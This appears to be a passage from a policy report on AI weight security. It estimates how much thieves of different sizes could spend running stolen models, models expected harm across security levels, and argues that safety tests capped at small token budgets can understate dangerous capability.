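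Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold median for MIRI is much higher. His other estimates range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, mainly because o1 was so expensive that the later decline in cost at one score looked extremely steep.

In contrast, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices adjusted for capability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye look only for the cheapest model that reaches each score. Zhu also tried to measure the cost of completed tasks and couldn't establish any decline. But that series covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and Zhu says it can't be used to test Epoch AI's result.

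A thief who can choose any model will look for the cheapest one that works, so following the cheapest model seems the more relevant method. It may still exaggerate the decline, because a cheap model that has memorised a test would make the tested ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu finds signs that some models had seen benchmark questions in training, and excluding six suspect benchmarks removed much of the measured decline under two of his three methods.

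The table applies these rates to a task that costs $10,000 today.

| Estimate | Change in cost per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, whole market | 40% lower | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Adamczewski, lowest | 9 times lower | $1,100 | $120 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 times lower | $770 | $59 |
| MIRI, median | 73 times lower | $140 | $2 |
| Adamczewski, highest | 900 times lower | $11 | 1 cent |

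A thief with $10,000 could therefore do one such task today and, at Roodman and Bye's rate, 13 for the same money a year from now. A task that costs a hundred times the thief's budget today would become affordable in 1.8 years at their rate and in about nine years at Zhu's. A defender shouldn't assume that a task will stay too expensive for a small group for more than a year or two.

As with o3, the cost of running a stolen model falls much more slowly than these rates suggest. Zhu tracked each model's own list price and found that it fell by only about 7% a year. The cost of running a model can fall faster than its price. But if that cost fell 1.8-fold a year, in line with Li's figures for agent work, a hundredfold shortfall would still take almost eight years to disappear.

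### Estimated budgets for different thieves

The budgets below are illustrative, and the results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Thieves who rent compute pay $1 per million tokens, a little above the list price of Opus runs. Those who own it get one-tenth as much output as in Epoch AI's model. Tokens per task include input and cover all attempts, so a billion tokens would be enough for ten attempts at 100 million each.

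| Thief and assumed resources | Binding limit | Plausible tokens per task | Plausible number of tasks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group with $10,000 | Minimum hardware and the skill to use it, then total money | 1 billion | 10 | Low, because skill varies so much |
| Criminal organisation with $1 million | Total money | 1 billion for hard tasks, 1 million for routine ones | 1,000 hard or 1 million routine | Low to medium, because rents are uncertain |
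| Company with 10,000 H100-equivalents to spare for a month | Capacity over time | 1 billion | 20,000 | Medium for the capacity, low for how much it would spare |
| Small state with 2,000 H100-equivalents to spare for a month | Capacity over time | 1 billion | 4,000 | Low, because few states publish their chip stocks |
| Large state using a site like Horinger for a month | Capacity over time and the training it gives up | 1 billion to 10 billion | 160,000 to 16,000 | Medium for the capacity, low for how much it would spare |

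## Putting the thief's budget into the estimate of value and the security requirement

A developer deciding how well to guard its weights needs to combine each thief's budget with the chance that the thief succeeds. The expected harm from theft in a year is

R(L) = Σᵢ qᵢ(L) × nᵢ × hᵢ × [S(mᵢ) − W(mᵢ)]

where

- L is the developer's security level, from SL1 to SL5
- i is a class of thief, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all classes
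- qᵢ(L) is the chance that class i steals the weights within the year if the developer is at level L
- nᵢ is the number of tasks the thief wants done
- hᵢ is the harm from one success
- mᵢ is what the thief can spend on running a model for each task, or the total inference budget divided by nᵢ
- S(mᵢ) is the success rate with the stolen model at that spending, and W(mᵢ) is the best success rate the same money buys without theft.

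If W is higher than S, the term in brackets is set to zero, because the thief would use the alternative. Moving from SL3 to SL4 is worthwhile if it lowers R by more than the move costs.

Replacing harm with the thief's gain and leaving out q gives the value of the weights to that thief. This value also helps in estimating q, since people are more likely to attempt a theft they would gain from. For a thief who would sell the weights, the estimate should use the buyer's budget.

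The formula suits thieves who want particular tasks done. For a state that wants to train a successor model, a better version would replace the bracketed term with the months of progress that the theft saves, set n to one, and let h be the harm per month.

### The chance of theft

The weakest term is q. In 2024 RAND asked experts how feasible each route to the weights would be for each category of attacker, and published rounded averages of their scores. The scores cover what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone tries.

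The historical record is little help in estimating q. Bengio and colleagues know of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. RAND's known leaks, of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, apparently don't count as thefts. Even 30 developer-years without a theft would only rule out rates above about 10% a year, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Any value of q is therefore a judgement, and a developer should check whether a different value would change its decision.

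### A worked example

All the figures in this example are assumptions, loosely based on the illustration in which AISI has a model succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Suppose success starts at 5% with 2 million tokens and rises 5 points with each doubling, up to a plateau of 60%:

C(b) = 5 + 5 × log₂(b / 2 million), in per cent, up to 60

The developer considers the model dangerous if it succeeds on 40% of a set of harmful tasks. The curve reaches 40% at 256 million tokens, after seven doublings, and flattens at about 4 billion tokens. In a test capped at 50 million tokens, the model would score about 28%, and the developer would call it safe.

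AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 on average and under $60 at most. At the same cost per token, an attempt with 256 million tokens would cost about $50 to $300. The lower figure is probably too low, because the average includes runs that ended early. Either way, someone with a few hundred dollars could take this model past the danger threshold on a task they cared about.

The capped test gives the same 28% whether the curve flattens at 30%, 35% or 60%, so it can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The developer's verdict would be right if the curve flattened at 35%, because no budget would then take the model to 40%.

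The number of tasks matters as much as the total budget. The table assumes that a thief pays $1 per million tokens and divides the money equally among tasks.

| Total inference budget | 10 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 17% | near 0 |
| $1 million | 60% | 50% | 17% |
| $100 million | 60% | 60% | 50% |

At this price, the group with $10,000 can keep its success rate above 40% on up to 39 tasks, and the organisation with $1 million can do so on up to 3,900. A danger threshold therefore needs to specify a number of tasks and a budget as well as a success rate.

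#### Adding up the thieves

Now suppose the best open-weight model costs the same per token as the stolen one, and its success rate is 10 percentage points lower until it levels off at 30%. Three thieves have budgets like those estimated earlier. Each success by the small group, which has chosen its few tasks carefully, causes $50 million of harm, and each success by the other two causes $500,000.

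| Thief | Tasks and tokens per task | Stolen model | Open model | Harm added by theft | Chance of theft at SL3 | Chance of theft at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 10 at 1 billion | 50% | 30% | $100 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Criminal organisation | 1,000 at 1 billion | 50% | 30% | $100 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| Large state | 10,000 at 10 billion | 60% | 30% | $1.5 billion | 40% | 10% |

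Multiplying the harm in each row by the chance of theft and adding the results gives an expected harm of about $604 million a year at SL3 and $150 million at SL4. If SL4 costs $300 million a year more than SL3, it is worth the extra cost because it reduces expected harm by $453 million a year.

A developer that used the 50-million-token results for every thief would reach the opposite conclusion. The stolen model would score 28% and the open one 18%, and the expected harm would be $202 million at SL3 and $50 million at SL4. SL4 would then seem to prevent only $152 million of harm, about half its cost.

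Nearly all of the harm in this example comes from the state, so the result depends heavily on the state's chance of stealing the weights. If SL4 lowered that chance only from 40% to 30%, it would prevent about $153 million in harm and not be worth the money. An error in q can matter as much as an error in the token budget.

Some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are hard to value in money. A developer could instead limit the chance of a theft by anyone who would pass the danger threshold with the stolen model but not with an open one. All three thieves here meet that description. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 42% at SL3 and 10% at SL4. Under the capped test, this chance would come out as zero, because no thief would seem to reach 40%.

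### Choosing a budget for the tests

These calculations need the capability curve, so testers have to decide how far to measure it. The table compares five rules for deciding this, applied to the assumed model. The costs in the table are AISI's average and maximum costs per run, scaled to each budget.

| Rule | Largest budget tested | Success rate reported | Verdict at 40% | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
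| Fixed cap | 50 million tokens | 28% | Safe | $10,000 to $60,000 |
| Lowest cost per success | 2.7 million | 7% | Safe | $500 to $3,000 |
| Richest plausible thief | 10 billion | 60% | Dangerous | $2 million to $12 million |
| Test until the curve flattens | 8 billion | 60% | Dangerous | $1.6 million to $10 million |
| Extrapolate to 1 billion tokens, with a margin | 50 million | 50%, plus or minus 5 points | Dangerous | $10,000 to $60,000 |

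A fixed cap keeps testing cheap and lets testers compare models over time, but it isn't tied to any thief's budget. Course slides from Stanford (2026) put typical safety tests at under $100 and note that a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference. At the assumed price, $10 million divided between 10,000 tasks would buy a billion tokens for each, 20 times the cap in the example. Noam Brown's talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposed plotting performance against compute for this reason, and also proposed safety frameworks that account for realistic use at high compute.

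AISI suggests finding the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success, so that testers avoid spending tokens that achieve little. In the example this is about 2.7 million tokens, where the model succeeds 7% of the time and each success takes about 38 million tokens on average. At a budget of 256 million tokens, each success takes 640 million. The smaller budget is right for a thief who wants many successes, but it badly underestimates what the model can do for a thief who needs a particular hard task done.

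Using the richest plausible thief's budget avoids this mistake, but testers don't know that budget to within a factor of ten. Where the curve is still rising, a tenfold difference in budget changes the score by 17 points in the example. A developer might also assume the result applies to every thief, and guard against hobbyists as if they had a state's data centre. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve are useful, since performance at low budgets indicates what people with few resources could do. A developer should therefore read the curve at each thief's budget.

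Testers can look for a plateau without knowing anything about thieves. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether raising the budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. In the example, the curve flattens at 4 billion tokens, but testers would have to continue to 8 billion to see a full doubling without improvement. At 35 output tokens a second, a single run of that length would take about three weeks, which is longer than many testers have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get far less time with models before release, and that compute costs are rising sharply.

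#### When a plateau isn't one

With few runs, a curve can look flat by chance, and testers can't reliably tell a plateau from slow growth. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. That is 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three more successes per thousand runs. Each of their FrontierMath curves comes from 60 runs, so a single success in the last doubling adds about 5.5 points per tenfold increase to the measured slope.

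The test setup can also stop the improvement. McFadyen and colleagues mention step limits, timeouts and poor handling of long histories as possible causes. An agent may also get stuck where a new attempt, or a person, would not. Liu and colleagues compared coding agents with past human contestants on an optimisation problem from a programming contest. The agents' progress flattened within their runs of several days, but the contestants kept improving, and the ten best overtook the agents. Better solutions therefore existed, and a thief who had better software or divided the budget differently might find some of them.

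A plateau on one kind of task is also poor evidence of a plateau on another. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested models on offensive and defensive security work. Success on the offensive benchmark, Cybench, rose with spending, although the effect varied. On the defensive benchmark, BOTS v1, spending more and using tools more did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some other models. A developer that measured only defensive performance would wrongly conclude that a thief's budget hardly matters for attacks.

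#### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

When testers can't afford to reach the plateau, they can extend the measured curve. If D is the largest budget tested, T the thief's budget, s the slope in points per tenfold increase and e the possible error in that slope, then

estimated success at T = C(D) + (s ± e) × log₁₀(T / D)

The assumed curve rises about 16.6 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Extending it from 50 million to 1 billion tokens adds 21.6 points and gives the correct answer, 50%. If the slope could be wrong by 4 points, the estimate could be off by about 5 points either way. That margin grows the further the curve is extended, reaching 9 points at 10 billion tokens.

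At 10 billion tokens, the straight line gives 66%, which is already above the plateau of 60%, and at 100 billion it gives 83%. Real curves probably flatten too, since all four of Liu and colleagues' agents gained less from each tenfold increase at the largest budgets than at smaller ones. A straight line will therefore often overestimate what a rich thief gets, which is a safer mistake for a defender than underestimating it.

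Extrapolating from a measured curve can also underestimate what a larger budget would achieve. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with less than 30 million tokens, so a curve of complete successes measured up to 20 million would wrongly suggest that no budget is enough. Counting the steps an agent completes and including easier tasks of the same kind both give some warning of this error.

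The start of a single run is almost useless for forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested forecasts of how research agents would progress, on runs from 13 public sources. Given the first 5% to 20% of a run, no forecaster did better than assuming that the agent's score would stay where it was. Several runs of the same task were more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol could use them to rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and its ranking score rose from 0.42 with two runs to 0.63 with eight. But it still predicted gains that didn't happen, because progress comes in steps with long flat stretches between them.

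These results suggest testing in two stages. Testers could run every task several times at a modest budget, then spend most of their money on the tasks that seem to have the most room for improvement. They could stop once the curve crosses the danger threshold, flattens, or reaches the budget of the richest plausible thief. In the example, the curve reaches the 40% threshold at 256 million tokens, so stopping there would limit the bill for 1,000 runs to between $50,000 and $300,000. A developer that runs out of time first would have to extrapolate and add the margin.

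### Would every model need the highest level?

If more spending always raised the chance of success and thieves had no alternatives, a large enough budget would make any model look dangerous, and every developer would need SL5 for everything. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the example with three thieves.

| Change to the example | Harm that SL4 prevents each year, compared with SL3 | Is SL4 worth $300 million a year? |
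|---|---|---|
| None | $453 million | Yes |
| The stolen model flattens at 35% | $76 million | No |
| The state can spare only 64 million tokens per task | $153 million | No |
| The open model flattens at 55%, not 30% | $77 million | No |
| Ignore the open model altogether | $908 million | Yes |

A plateau, a shortage of hardware or a better open model can each change the answer on its own. The estimate can also fall after release. If open models are about half a year behind, a model that justifies SL4 when it is new may not justify it a year later. In the extreme case, as RAND noted in 2024, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

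But stolen weights are sometimes still worth a lot after subtracting the value of the alternatives. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) tested agents on laying out analogue circuits. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with about three times as many (34.5 million). This may be partly because the open models tended to run into the time limits, so the gap might shrink if they had longer.

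The objection is partly right about the newest models. Their performance on cyber tasks is still rising at the largest budgets in some tests, and open models stop improving on the hardest of those tasks. An estimate of the newest models' value will often justify strong security, though the same developer's older and smaller models may need much less.

### Strong security takes longer to build than a model

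A developer learns a model's capability curve only after training it, which is too late to start building the strongest protection, Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

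The draft covers only measures that developers have to plan years ahead. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, and current AI chips lack some that the draft requires. Buildings need shielding against stray radio signals, and the shielding is best designed in from the start. Staff need vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help.

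SL5 would also make a model harder to use. Thiergart and colleagues want the whole network cut off from the outside world, with the weights in a separate enclave inside it. Only tested and signed code could run in the enclave, so researchers couldn't experiment there interactively. Each enclave would have to be in one building, which might rule out training across several sites.

Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave the enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long. This works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need, and inference scaling increases that output. A site completing 53,000 runs a day, each of 100 million tokens, would produce about 160 gigabytes of text daily and match the size of Kimi K2.6's weights in three days. That is the lower estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's chain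 of thought before its answers leave the enclave.

The standard doesn't cover what a thief would spend on inference. It defines the adversary by the resources available for the theft, about 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. It applies to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds chosen by each developer. The developer in the example could therefore follow the standard exactly and still leave its model out, because the result of the capped test was 28%. The standard could close this gap by requiring each threshold to include a number of tasks and a token budget per task, based on the thieves the developer expects.

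RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic timeline. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that developers can build them now with proven technology. The designs include data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND's summary describes the adversary as the most advanced states but doesn't mention their inference budgets.

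The two timetables are compatible because RAND's facilities would only run finished models, while the standard also covers training and research. A developer using such a facility would still need to protect the weights at the site where it trained the model. RAND's advice to begin detailed design and prototyping also suggests that the facilities are unlikely to open soon.

#### Acting before the curve is known

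If scores at a given budget rise by g points a year from one model to the next, and stronger security takes t years to put in place, a developer with a danger threshold of θ should start when its tests show

θ − s × log₁₀(T / D) − g × t

In the example, θ is 40, and a thief with a billion tokens would score 21.6 points higher than the 50-million-token test shows. Suppose g is 20 points a year and the developer needs six months to put the security in place. The developer should then start work when the score on the capped test reaches about 8%. If it tested at a billion tokens, it could wait until the score reached 30%.

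A developer that hasn't built the facilities yet has to start building from a forecast, because it can't wait for any test score. Over two and a half years, g × t is 50 points, which is more than the whole threshold, so the starting point is below zero even with the best possible test. That makes the task force's plan sensible, because under it developers make the slow investments now and decide later, when they can measure the curve, whether to accept the inconvenience of using them.

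Such a forecast can use trends across models. MIRI finds that curves shift upwards over time and that the largest useful token budget grows, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. In AISI's cyber results, however, newer models gained more from extra tokens. A developer planning for a model two years away should therefore expect a higher curve, a later plateau and, on cyber tasks, probably a steeper slope.

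An uncertain forecast can justify building early. Suppose early construction costs an extra $100 million and brings SL4 forward by two and a half years. If the next model resembles the one in the example, SL4 prevents $453 million of harm a year and costs $300 million a year, a net gain of about $380 million over the period before subtracting the extra $100 million. If the next model flattens at 35%, the developer has wasted the $100 million. Building early is worthwhile if the chance of the more capable model is above about one in four.

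The number of tokens a thief can afford also grows after release, as AISI notes, because token prices fall. If a stolen model becomes 1.8 times cheaper to run each year, its success rate in the example rises by about 4 percentage points a year for the same money. A thief who could afford 64 million tokens per task at release would start at 30% and reach 40% after about two years and four months. Open models would usually reach 40% sooner, but not on tasks where their progress has stalled. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, so on those tasks it should base its estimate of harm on what a thief could afford later as well as on the day of the theft.
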